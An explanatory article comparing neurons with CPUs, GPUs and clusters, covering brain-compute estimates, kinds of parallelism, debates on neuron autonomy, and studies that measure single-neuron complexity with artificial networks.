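# Brains and parallel computers: what comparing neurons with processors shows about the limits of AI hardware

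## What are neurons, processors and parallel computing?

Parallel computing means carrying out many calculations at the same time instead of one after another. Nearly all modern AI depends on it. Chatbots and image generators run on artificial neural networks, which consist mostly of very large tables of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. Most of the multiplications don't need each other's results, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits can do thousands of them at once. The human brain also works in parallel, but it does so with about 86 billion neurons, the cells that receive and send its signals. They can all be active at the same time, though each is very slow compared with electronic circuits.

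Researchers and commentators have compared brains with parallel computers for decades, usually to estimate how much hardware a machine would need to do what a person does. The comparison is difficult, partly because "parallel" means different things for a brain and a chip, and partly because no single number measures what either can do.

### How neurons signal

A typical neuron has a cell body, or soma; dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs; and an axon, a long projection that carries its output away. The axon splits at its far end into endings that meet other cells at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Carlsmith (2020) explained how this signalling works in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His impression was that this much of neuroscience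 is basically settled, but that how the brain as a whole processes information is not.

Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of ions (electrically charged atoms) different inside and outside the cell, which produces a small voltage across the membrane. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the thin gap between this neuron and the next. The chance that a spike causes release ranges from less than 10% at some sites to more than 90% at others. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which opens more channels and moves that neuron's voltage slightly towards or away from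 its threshold.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and the synaptic weight is the expected size of its effect on the receiving cell. A neuron has thousands of synapses, so its voltage at any moment reflects many recent excitatory and inhibitory events. In a simple account, the neuron fires when enough excitatory events occur close together in time, but the dendrites may also transform the inputs on the way to the soma. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells a synapse connects, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning. Neurons also signal in other ways, including through direct electrical junctions and chemicals that spread through whole groups of cells.

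The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a likely range of 61 to 73 billion, which does not overlap the range for men. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although his own group had made the lower count. The dispute matters little for a comparison with computers, because other quantities in the comparison are uncertain by factors of ten or more. It matters more that most neurons lie outside the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually associate with thinking. *The uniqueness of the human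 brain*, a 2024 review, reports about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, or 19% of the total.

The brain has far more synapses than neurons. By most estimates, a neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, which makes 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros).

Firing rates are also disputed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10. He settled on 0.1 to 1. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overrepresent active neurons, since those that rarely fire are easy to miss. A range of roughly 0.1 to 10 spikes a second covers most of these views, and at any of those rates a neuron is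 silent nearly all the time.

### Cores, GPUs and clusters

Digital processors work in steps. A clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second, sets off each step. A central processing unit, or CPU, has several cores, each of which carries out its own stream of instructions, such as fetching a number, comparing it with another, and jumping to a different part of the program if it is larger. One core can sort a list while another decodes a video. Much of a core's circuitry is used to follow varied instructions quickly, and comparatively little is used for arithmetic.

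A graphics processing unit, or GPU, reverses these proportions. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, which requires applying the same calculation to millions of dots on a screen. A GPU therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic circuits, called lanes, and many lanes share one stream of instructions. On Nvidia's chips, a group of 32 lanes executes the same instruction at the same time, each on its own numbers. If some lanes need one branch of the program and the rest need another, the group runs the branches in turn, and some lanes sit idle each time. Neural networks rarely have this problem because their work is almost entirely multiplication and addition in a regular pattern. GPUs for AI also have special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Chips that do many similar calculations at once are generally called accelerators.

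The speed of such chips is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations they perform per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A chip's FLOP/s depends heavily on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) used for each number. The traditional standard is 32 bits, but 16, 8 or even 4 are often enough for AI programs, and a chip can do many more operations per second on the shorter numbers.

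Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, gives an idea of the scale. For the version that comes eight to a board, NVIDIA (2026) lists 4.5e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 9e15 with 4-bit numbers. (The headline figures are twice as high, but they apply only when half the entries in a table are zeros that the chip can skip.) At 32 bits the ordinary lanes reach 7.5e13, a sixtieth of the 8-bit figure. The chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, can move 7.7 terabytes per second between that memory and the arithmetic circuits (its memory bandwidth), and draws up to 1,000 watts. All of these figures are maximums, and real programs fall short of them. According to NVIDIA, systems built on the B200's successor, Rubin, are already shipping.

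The B200's clock runs at about 2 billion ticks a second, according to *NVIDIA B200 vs NVIDIA GB200 Full Specs*, a third-party listing. That is about 2 million ticks in the millisecond that one spike lasts. At its peak, the chip completes more than 2 million 8-bit operations per tick. At this clock rate, it would need roughly 19,000 ordinary lanes to reach the 32-bit figure, if each lane does one multiplication and one addition per tick.

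Large AI systems need more than one chip. An NVIDIA DGX B200 server holds eight B200 chips and two CPUs with 112 cores in total, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. A cluster consists of many such servers and an interconnect, the links that carry data from chip to chip. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. NVIDIA gives 14.4 terabytes per second for the eight chips on a B200 board and 0.8 terabytes per second for the board's connection to the network. In the simplest way of training a neural network on a cluster, every chip holds a copy of the network and processes its own batch of examples, then all the chips exchange results before the next batch begins.

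### What "parallel" covers

A person who calls the brain "massively parallel" may have any of four properties in mind, and they do not always go together.

The simplest measure of parallelism is the number of units that act at once, but that number depends on what counts as a unit and as acting. If the brain's 86 billion neurons fire once a second on average, about 86 million of them, or one in a thousand, start a spike in a given millisecond, while the rest are at most taking in signals. Similarly, a B200 has 19,000 lanes but can perform 2 million operations per clock cycle, and either number could serve as its count. The common comparison of 86 billion neurons with a few processors uses the largest plausible count for the brain and the smallest for the machine.

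Parallel systems also differ in whether each unit follows its own instructions. CPU cores do, but the lanes within a group on a GPU do not. Neurons have no instructions in the programmer's sense, but each neuron's response depends on its own shape, channels and synaptic weights, so two neurons can respond quite differently to the same input.

Processors and neurons also differ in timing. Lanes and cores advance on the ticks of a clock, whereas a neuron fires whenever its voltage crosses the threshold, and the brain has no standard clock for all neurons. A cluster is in between, because each chip runs on its own clock and software makes the faster chips wait at agreed points.

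The last property is where memory is located. Synaptic weights are physical features of the synapses they affect, so the brain does not have to fetch them. A conventional computer stores its numbers in one place and does arithmetic on them in another. Chip designers reduce this separation by putting fast memory near the arithmetic circuits, but this memory is far too small to hold a large neural network.

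| | Units acting at once | Own instructions for each unit? | Shared clock? | Memory beside the arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | About 86 billion neurons, of which a small fraction fire in any millisecond | No program, but each neuron responds in its own way | No | Yes, weights are in the synapses |
| CPU | Tens of cores | Yes | Broadly yes | Only small stores; the rest is on separate chips |
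| GPU (B200) | About 19,000 lanes, plus circuits that multiply blocks of numbers | No, groups of lanes share instructions | Yes | Only small stores; 180 GB lies next to the processor, not within it |
| Cluster | Thousands of GPUs | Each chip can run its own program, though in training most run the same one | No, software keeps the chips in step | Each chip has its own memory; other data must cross the interconnect |

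### Running a system and training it

FLOP/s measures the rate of computation, and FLOP measures the total amount. Running compute is the FLOP/s a finished system needs to operate at a useful speed, while training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Training a system to do a task takes far more computation than having it do the task once, because training runs the system over and over and adjusts its weights each time. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself during training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many.

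At its theoretical 8-bit peak, a B200 could classify 450,000 pictures a second with ResNet-152, and would need 37 minutes to do as many operations as training the model took. Neither number is realistic, because no program keeps all of a chip's circuits busy. Carlsmith points out that even fast circuits stand idle when they can't get their data in time. He estimates how many operations a computer would need to perform the same tasks as the brain, assuming that its memory and communication are adequate. His estimates don't assume that neurons do anything resembling floating-point arithmetic.

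### Three conclusions about hardware

People draw incompatible conclusions from these facts, largely because they look at different ones.

Some people conclude that AI hardware falls far short of the brain. If each neuron is a small processor, the brain's 86 billion neurons outnumber the lanes on any one chip by a factor of several million. The gap is wider if dendrites, or the proteins inside each cell, also compute. Carlsmith lists estimates of this kind at about 1e21 operations per second, which is the combined peak 8-bit throughput of about 220,000 B200s.

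Others count operations instead of units and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and a single B200 exceeds that several times over. On this view, the hardware to run such a system already exists. Carlsmith did not infer that the system would follow soon, because someone still has to create the software, which for a neural network means paying for the training.

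A third group thinks machines need a different kind of hardware, and that the debate should not be about quantity. They point out that the brain keeps its memory where it computes, has no clock, and runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one B200 can draw. A neuron's synapses work only when spikes arrive, whereas an ordinary accelerator often spends time and power multiplying by zero. The group proposes neuromorphic chips, which imitate neural tissue. These chips usually keep memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic and are active only when a signal comes in.

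## Is a neuron a semi-autonomous processor?

People who argue that AI hardware falls far short of the brain often start by treating each neuron as a small computer. In *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), the cognitive biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch described single neurons as "complex, semi-autonomous computing systems" and objected that standard neural-network models leave this out. In a 2025 personal essay, the blogger farzandfz put it more bluntly, calling a neuron "a processor in itself" and concluding that replicating one would take millions of transistors.

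"Semi-autonomous" could mean that a neuron keeps its own state, acts without a global clock, changes its own synapses by local rules, or maintains itself as a living cell. There is good evidence that neurons do all four, but a neuron also depends heavily on the cells around it, and we can't infer from these properties how much computing a neuron does.

### What a neuron does by itself

A neuron's response depends on both its present input and its own past. Its voltage holds a brief record of recent synaptic events, and Fitch lists slower stores of information, including the synapses, the shape of the dendrites, and chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes the cell uses. In *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024) reanalysed recordings from flies, mice, rats and a salamander. They estimated how much each recent moment of a neuron's input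 and output contributed to its response. These weightings changed with the kind of input, for instance when experimenters raised the average current injected into a mouse neuron. The cells therefore carried a record of their recent spikes and changed how strongly that record affected their responses.

No global clock sets the time of a spike. When experimenters repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into a neuron, it fires at the same moments to within milliseconds. Under a constant current, the timing varies from trial to trial, so precise timing seems to come from changes in the input. However, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, describe several brain rhythms, between 4 and 100 cycles a second, that help to coordinate distant regions. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand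 a Microprocessor?*, allow that such oscillations may act as clock signals. If so, the resemblance to a processor's clock is loose, because a rhythm only makes neurons more likely to fire at some moments than at others.

Many synapses also change according to a local rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The synaptic weight rises if an input spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires, and falls if it arrives shortly after. The synapse can detect this order because the neuron's spike also travels back into the dendrites. Patel and colleagues explain that the spike lets in calcium there, which enables changes at particular synapses. Engineers instead usually train artificial networks with backpropagation, which calculates the change to every weight from an error measured at the output of the whole network.

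Finally, a neuron is alive. It makes its own proteins, repairs damage and grows new branches, and no transistor does anything similar.

But neurons also depend heavily on other cells. Nearly all of a neuron's inputs come from them. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread among many neurons, alter how readily whole groups of cells fire and how much their synapses change, so the "local" learning rule is partly controlled from outside the neuron. A typical neuron sends its output down a single axon, which may reach thousands of cells, but the neuron can't send different messages to different cells. Neurons also need other cells to survive. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2013) points out that glia, the brain's supporting cells, surround and nourish neurons and may also influence their firing in some detail.

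### Neurons, cores and GPU lanes

A processor core also depends on its surroundings for power, a clock signal and a program. It is a processor because of how it uses the program. Jonas and Kording describe this for the MOS 6502, a chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch the relevant circuits on or off. To add two numbers, for example, an arithmetic circuit adds the contents of two registers (very small stores inside the chip) and puts the result in a register. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The same circuits can run a different game if the instructions in memory are changed.

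Neurons have no such cycle. A neuron can learn, and it can respond differently in different states, but nobody can load a new task into it, because what it does depends on its shape, channels and weights. It is still more independent than a GPU lane, which can skip its group's instruction but can't execute a different one in the meantime.

| | Neuron | CPU core | GPU lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state? | Yes, from its voltage to the shape of its dendrites | Yes, in registers | Yes, in registers |
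| What sets its timing? | Mainly its inputs | A clock | A clock |
| Acts independently of its neighbours? | Yes, though it responds to them | Yes | No |
| Runs any program? | No | Yes | Only together with its group |
| Changes its own settings through use? | Yes, by local rules | Only if a program does so | Only if a program does so |
| Maintains itself? | Yes, with help from glia | No | No |

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* compares the neuron with a much smaller component, calling it arguably the closest equivalent to a transistor. The comparison makes sense for choosing which part to start from when describing a circuit, but it fails as a description of the part itself. A transistor in the 6502 processor has three terminals and always responds to the same input in the same way, while a neuron has thousands of inputs and responds partly at random.

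### Neurons as agents

In *Competition in the brain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008) made a bolder claim about independence, arguing that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials. He had long held that one can explain a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler "homunculi", or little men, until the simplest do so little that a machine could replace them. He still thought this was basically right, but now believed that he had stopped one step too early. In a computer, every circuit gets the power it needs however well it performs, whereas he argued that neurons win resources by connecting effectively and gaining influence in their networks. He borrowed the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's phrase "selfish neurons", but he did not think neurons were conscious in any rich sense, and he described them as "good team players", unlike cancer cells.

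Dennett took the idea further in a later talk, *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*. Gizmodo quotes him as calling neurons "much more autonomous and much more interesting than any switch". His evidence was the brain's ability to reorganise itself. When the neuroscientist Mike Merzenich sutured two of a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex that represented them shrank, then soon returned to roughly their old size after he removed the sutures. Dennett asked why idle neurons would take on new work, and suggested that a neuron without work loses its supply of neuromodulators and eventually dies.

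Dennett's most speculative suggestion was that human neurons might have recovered some of the selfish behaviour of their free-swimming ancestors. Conscious Entities replied that this confuses a neuron's life as a cell with its function as a signalling device. A neuron that escaped control in this way would grow and consume, which is cancer and not a new way of processing information. Merzenich's result also has a more ordinary explanation that doesn't require selfish neurons. If active synapses gain strength at the expense of inactive ones, neurons that lose one source of input will come to respond to another. In any case, Dennett's view gives little support to the claim that computers can't match neurons, because he continued to call the brain a computer, though one unlike any in ordinary use, and to insist that a machine could replace an individual neuron.

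Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", as a thought about rain is about rain. Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, proposed that living cells have a microscopic precursor of it, because they rearrange their own structure in response to damage, the distribution of nutrients, and other things that happen to them. He called this goal-directedness "nano-intentionality" and argued that cognition needs it as a building block. No existing computer or computer component has it, he wrote, so it clearly distinguishes brains from artificial systems.

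Conscious Entities (2008) doubted that the cell's behaviour is about anything. It argued that what looks like a goal is partly just fitness for a result, as a black cloud is fit to produce rain, and partly purpose that observers read into the cell. A reader objected that a cloud reacts to the same gust in the same way twice, while a cell can "remember" a solution by changing its structure. The blog accepted that this difference matters but still did not see meaning in it. It also noted that in Fitch's account, a mind arises largely from the way neurons process information together, which a computer might copy. And if silicon components can't respond as flexibly as an amoeba does, a computer could perhaps simulate the amoeba's molecules instead. These objections don't refute Fitch's claim about existing machines, but they weaken any inference from it to what machines can compute.

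### The neuron as a controller

Moore and colleagues gave the idea of neurons with goals a mathematical form. In their model, a neuron is a feedback controller: it receives a signal from its environment, which includes the rest of the brain, and fires so as to push that environment towards a target state. The simplest version has one input *x* and one output *u*:

*x*(t+1) = *a*·*x*(t) + *b*·*u*(t)

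Here *a* describes how the environment changes by itself, and *b* is how strongly the neuron affects it. If the target is *x* = 0, the neuron's output is its input times a synaptic weight *w*, and there is no penalty on output, then the best weight is *w* = −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5, *w* is −2.4. An input of 1 then produces an output of −2.4, and the next input is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

A real neuron has no way to look up *a* and *b*. Moore and colleagues showed that it could find the right weight from past pairs of inputs and outputs, without ever representing its environment explicitly. Apart from a positive scaling factor, the weight is

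*w* ∼ Σ *u*(t)·*x*(t) − *c*·Σ *u*(t)·*x*(t+1)

where *c* measures the similarity between successive inputs and is normally less than 1. The first sum grows when input spikes come just before the neuron's own spikes, and the second grows when they come just after. The formula therefore resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, including the finding that weakening is usually smaller than strengthening. It also gives a reason for the weakening, which is otherwise puzzling because an input that arrives after a spike can't have caused it. In the model, the late input carries information about whether the spike had the intended effect.

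The model also needs noise. If the output is always exactly *w* times the input, the data determine only the sum *a* + *bw*, so the neuron can't estimate *a* and *b* separately when its environment changes. In simulations, a controller without noise failed to adapt to such a change, and a small disturbance then often made it unstable. Adding a tiny amount of random variation to the output prevented this. Moore and colleagues suggest that the unreliability of real synapses may serve this purpose.

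Single neurons can sometimes affect events far away. The paper cites experiments in which rodents learned to report the electrical stimulation of one neuron in the cortex, and others in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved the animal's whiskers. But Moore and colleagues call each of their model's explanations circumstantial evidence. They assume a linear environment and leave the interaction of many such controllers to future work. In the recordings they reanalysed, the experimenters had cut the neurons off from the feedback loop, so those data can't show that the cells control anything. Even if the model is right, a neuron need not have interests in Dennett's sense, since a thermostat is also a feedback controller.

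### How well can experiments identify a neuron's role?

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the 6502 microprocessor. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and recorded the simulation while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all the games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also switched on at rates closely related to the brightness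 of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of the five examples in the paper had a direct role in setting that brightness.

Other methods did somewhat better. One tested which areas' activity predicted activity in other areas. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but missed an influence in the other direction. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors with a few underlying signals, and detected the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Neither explained how the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

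Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, which evolved and is organised differently. They also concede that damaging transistors might have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Their result is still a reason to doubt confident statements about what a neuron is for. They knew exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs and had a complete wiring diagram, but the standard analyses did not recover each transistor's role in the chip. Similarly, researchers may be able to show that a neuron transforms its inputs in a complicated way long before they can say whether it is predicting, controlling or doing something else. The study does not support the view that neurons are simple switches either.

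### From independence to computing power

Fitch's 2023 paper claims that neurons are semi-autonomous and that each is roughly equivalent in capacity to an entire neural-network model of the 1990s. Evidence for the capacity claim has to come from measurements of how complicated a neuron's responses are, such as attempts to imitate one with a deep artificial network. A neuron's independence isn't evidence of its capacity, because independence concerns how work is organised rather than how much is done. A thermostat, for example, keeps its own state and acts without a shared clock, but it computes almost nothing. In a DGX B200 server, the CPU cores are the independent units, but the GPUs have nearly all the arithmetic capacity.

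A machine can simulate independent neurons without giving each one its own independent processor. Two neurons with different weights and thresholds may follow the same equations, so a program can store the differences as numbers and update both neurons with the same instruction. This suits GPU lanes well. It becomes harder if the neurons need different equations, so independence can still affect how efficiently a given chip simulates them.

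The 6502 also shows that the computing power a simulation needs depends heavily on its level of detail. Jonas and Kording's simulation, which tracked every transistor and wire and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, was too slow to play the games for any reasonable time. Emulators that reproduce only the chip's instructions run the same games at full speed on cheap modern hardware. Engineers can leave out the transistors because they know which features of the chip matter to the games, but nobody yet has comparable knowledge of a neuron.

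## How much does a single neuron compute?

Neuroscientists usually measure how complicated a neuron's responses are by trying to predict its output from its input. The larger the model they need to make accurate predictions, the more the neuron may be computing.

### The point neuron

The simplest models are point neurons, which add up weighted inputs and ignore the structure of the dendrites. A common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, has a single voltage *V*:

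*V*(t+1) = *k*·*V*(t) + Σ *w*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ(t)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if a spike arrives at synapse *i* during that time step and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the synaptic weight. The factor *k* is slightly below 1, so the voltage leaks away when no input arrives. If *V* reaches a threshold, the model fires and *V* drops back. The units in most artificial neural networks are simpler still, because they keep no voltage from one step to the next. They apply a fixed function to the weighted sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

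Integrate-and-fire models take little computation. Carlsmith cites estimates of 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per cell. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which also treats the neuron as a single point but simulates its ion channels opening and closing, needs about a million FLOP/s.

Point neurons also predict real spikes fairly well in some experiments. Carlsmith cites a review of tests in which experimenters injected a fluctuating current into the soma. Simple models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60 to 100% in a type of inhibitory cell. But a current injected into the soma bypasses the dendrites, so these tests can't show whether the dendrites matter.

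### What dendrites add

A signal from a distant synapse fades on its way to the soma and often dies out within its own branch. A point neuron can allow for this by giving distant synapses smaller weights, but weights alone can't represent the effect of the voltage-sensitive channels in dendrites. These channels make a dendrite's responses non-linear, so two inputs together can have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

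Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, review several electrical events that these channels produce. Some are sodium spikes, brief pulses within a dendrite that resemble the spike at the soma. A sodium spike occurs only when inputs reach a short stretch of dendrite within a few milliseconds of each other. Others are plateau potentials, which last much longer and depend on calcium channels or NMDA receptors.

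NMDA receptors are found at many excitatory synapses. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, so neurotransmitter alone has little effect. If other inputs have already raised the local voltage, the block weakens and current flows in, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors nearby. A group of synapses active on one branch can therefore cause a large response that they would not cause if they were scattered across the cell. Makarov and colleagues describe a theory in which plateaus, or sustained rises in a dendrite's voltage, let a neuron recognise a sequence. For example, if groups of cells representing different places activate different parts of a dendrite in the right order, a single spike from the neuron could represent a path through those places.

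It is less clear how often dendritic branches act independently in a living brain. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings in which dendrites produced spikes 5 to 10 times as often as the soma. According to Makarov and colleagues, brain-slice experiments and early simulations suggested that branches are highly independent, but recent recordings in living animals found isolated dendritic events to be much rarer than expected. They also cite modelling work that found far fewer functional subunits than branches in pyramidal neurons.

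A single dendrite in a human neuron may be able to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is active. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports calcium-based dendritic spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and become smaller as the input gets stronger. Makarov and colleagues explain that this response makes the XOR computation possible.

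A point neuron can't compute XOR. To fire for either input alone, both weights must exceed its positive threshold, but then their sum exceeds it too, so it also fires when both inputs are active. A dendrite that responds strongly to an input of 1 and weakly to an input of 2 can compute XOR, which researchers had thought required a network with more than one layer. This doesn't show that a neuron does a large amount of computing, because a network of three simple units can also compute XOR.

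### Networks that imitate a neuron

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, measured how much the dendrites' non-linear steps matter. They activated the synapses of a detailed simulated pyramidal neuron in many different spatial patterns and tried to predict how fast it would fire. According to Carlsmith, a one-layer network, essentially a point neuron, explained 82% of the variance in the output, and a two-layer network explained 94%. In the two-layer network, each unit in the hidden layer (between input and output) represents a dendritic branch with its own non-linear response, and the output unit represents the soma. The extra layer removed two-thirds of the unexplained variance, though the point neuron had already captured most of the behaviour.

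Average firing rates leave out the timing of individual spikes. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) set a much stricter test in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They simulated a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell deep in the cortex, and fed random spikes into its 1,278 synaptic inputs. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

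A temporal convolutional network gave a good fit, but ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, did not. The convolutional network passes a sliding window of recent input through the same weights at each time step. It had seven layers with 128 channels each, a channel being one unit's output over time. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its AUC (area under the curve) for predicting spikes was 0.9911. This means that for a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike and another without, there is a 99.1% chance that the network assigned the spike millisecond a higher probability of a spike.

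Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors' voltage-dependent current from the simulated cell. Without it, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's output. The cell still had its branching dendrites and its other channels, so most of the difficulty in predicting its output came from the NMDA receptors.

Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network would cost to run. In his reckoning, each channel applies a separate weight to each of 35 successive time steps of every input:

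- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

That makes about 9 million multiplications per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. Each comes with an addition, so the total is about 2e10 FLOP/s per cell. For 1e11 neurons, that is about 2e21 FLOP/s, or the peak 8-bit throughput of about 440,000 B200 chips. Per neuron, this is a million times more computation than a point neuron's firing rule requires.

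Carlsmith saw the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but not as strong evidence by itself. Beniaguev and colleagues had described their network as an upper limit and thought a smaller one probably existed. The brain may not need such precise predictions of voltages and spikes. The multiplication also treats every neuron in the brain as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, although about four-fifths of neurons lie outside the cortex.

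The figure could also be too low. The simulated cell might leave out things that matter in a real one, and the network did not have to learn as a neuron does. Aizenbud and colleagues (2026), including Beniaguev, Segev and London, studied human cells in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. Their title attributes this complexity to the shape of the dendrites as well as to the synapses. If shape matters that much, no single type of cell can represent all the others.

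### A smaller network for the same neuron

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found the kind of smaller network that Beniaguev and colleagues had expected. Spieler's group suspected that a convolutional network was a poor match for a neuron. A convolutional network has no memory of its own, so it has to reprocess a long stretch of past input every millisecond, while a neuron carries that information forward in its voltage and chemical concentrations.

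Their model, the ELM neuron, therefore has a set of memory units that decay at different speeds. Each unit *m* follows the rule

*m*(t) = *κ*·*m*(t−1) + *λ*·(1−*κ*)·Δ*m*(t), with *κ* = exp(−1/*τ*)

where *τ* is the unit's timescale in milliseconds and *λ* sets how quickly new information enters. With *τ* = 25, *κ* is 0.96, so the unit loses about 4% of its contents each millisecond. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the update Δ*m* from the synaptic inputs and the present contents of all the memory units.

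On the data from Beniaguev's simulated cell, the ELM neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 trainable parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. An LSTM, a standard type of network with memory, needed 266,000. Spieler and colleagues also made a version called Branch-ELM, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses in groups, as if they were on the same branch. It needed about 8,000 parameters, and the smallest successful version had 5,329.

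| Model of the same simulated cell | Parameters | Spike prediction (AUC) | Voltage error (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.29 |
| ELM with one memory unit and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.926 | 1.60 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 0.66 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | About 10 million | 0.991 | 0.71 |

We can repeat Carlsmith's calculation for the 8,000-parameter model. If each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1.6e18 FLOP/s for 1e11 cells. This is more than a thousand times less than 2e21 FLOP/s, though the model matches the same cell equally well. The larger figure was therefore mostly due to the type of network Beniaguev and colleagues used.

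The point neuron still fit worse, with a voltage error more than three times as large. The ELM neuron also did much worse without its hidden layer, and it needed about 20 memory units to match the cell closely, far more than conventional simple models have. On this evidence, a layer 5 pyramidal cell is several times as complicated as a point neuron, measured in parameters. Spieler and colleagues warn that the model size required depends on what counts as a good enough fit, and that their model doesn't explain the cell's biological mechanisms.

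### What a good score can hide

A model can explain nearly all of a neuron's voltage and still miss the most important moments. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) showed this with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. The simulated neuron received 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, with spike patterns like those expected in an animal running around a circular track. Of the excitatory inputs, 240 were in clusters, each on a single branch.

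With the cell's output spikes switched off, a two-layer network explained 96% of the variance in the voltage at the soma. Deeper and more densely connected networks did no better. But the errors were largest near the firing threshold, where the network missed small voltage jumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites. Despite their size, these jumps strongly influenced when the cell fired.

Kim and colleagues therefore divided the voltage into two parts. They simulated the cell with the dendrites' sodium channels blocked, then subtracted the result from the normal voltage to find the channels' contribution. With the channels blocked, a single unit with one fixed non-linear response predicted the voltage almost as well as a model with many units. The sodium channels' contribution was much harder to predict, and required several subunits that matched the clusters of synapses, each with an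 internal state that changed over time so that it could respond briefly to a sustained input. Subunits with fixed responses did less than half as well. The sum of the two models predicted the cell's spikes slightly better than a single network did.

This makes Poirazi's 94% less reassuring, because the variance that a model doesn't explain may include the events that set off spikes. It also casts some doubt on AUC, the measure used to compare the convolutional network with the ELM neuron. A neuron is silent in almost every millisecond, and Kim and colleagues found that measures of this type could not distinguish predictions made with dendritic spikes from those made without them, although other measures showed a clear difference. However, their neuron was also simulated. The real test would be to record a large share of a neuron's inputs together with its voltage in a living animal, which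 nobody can yet do well.

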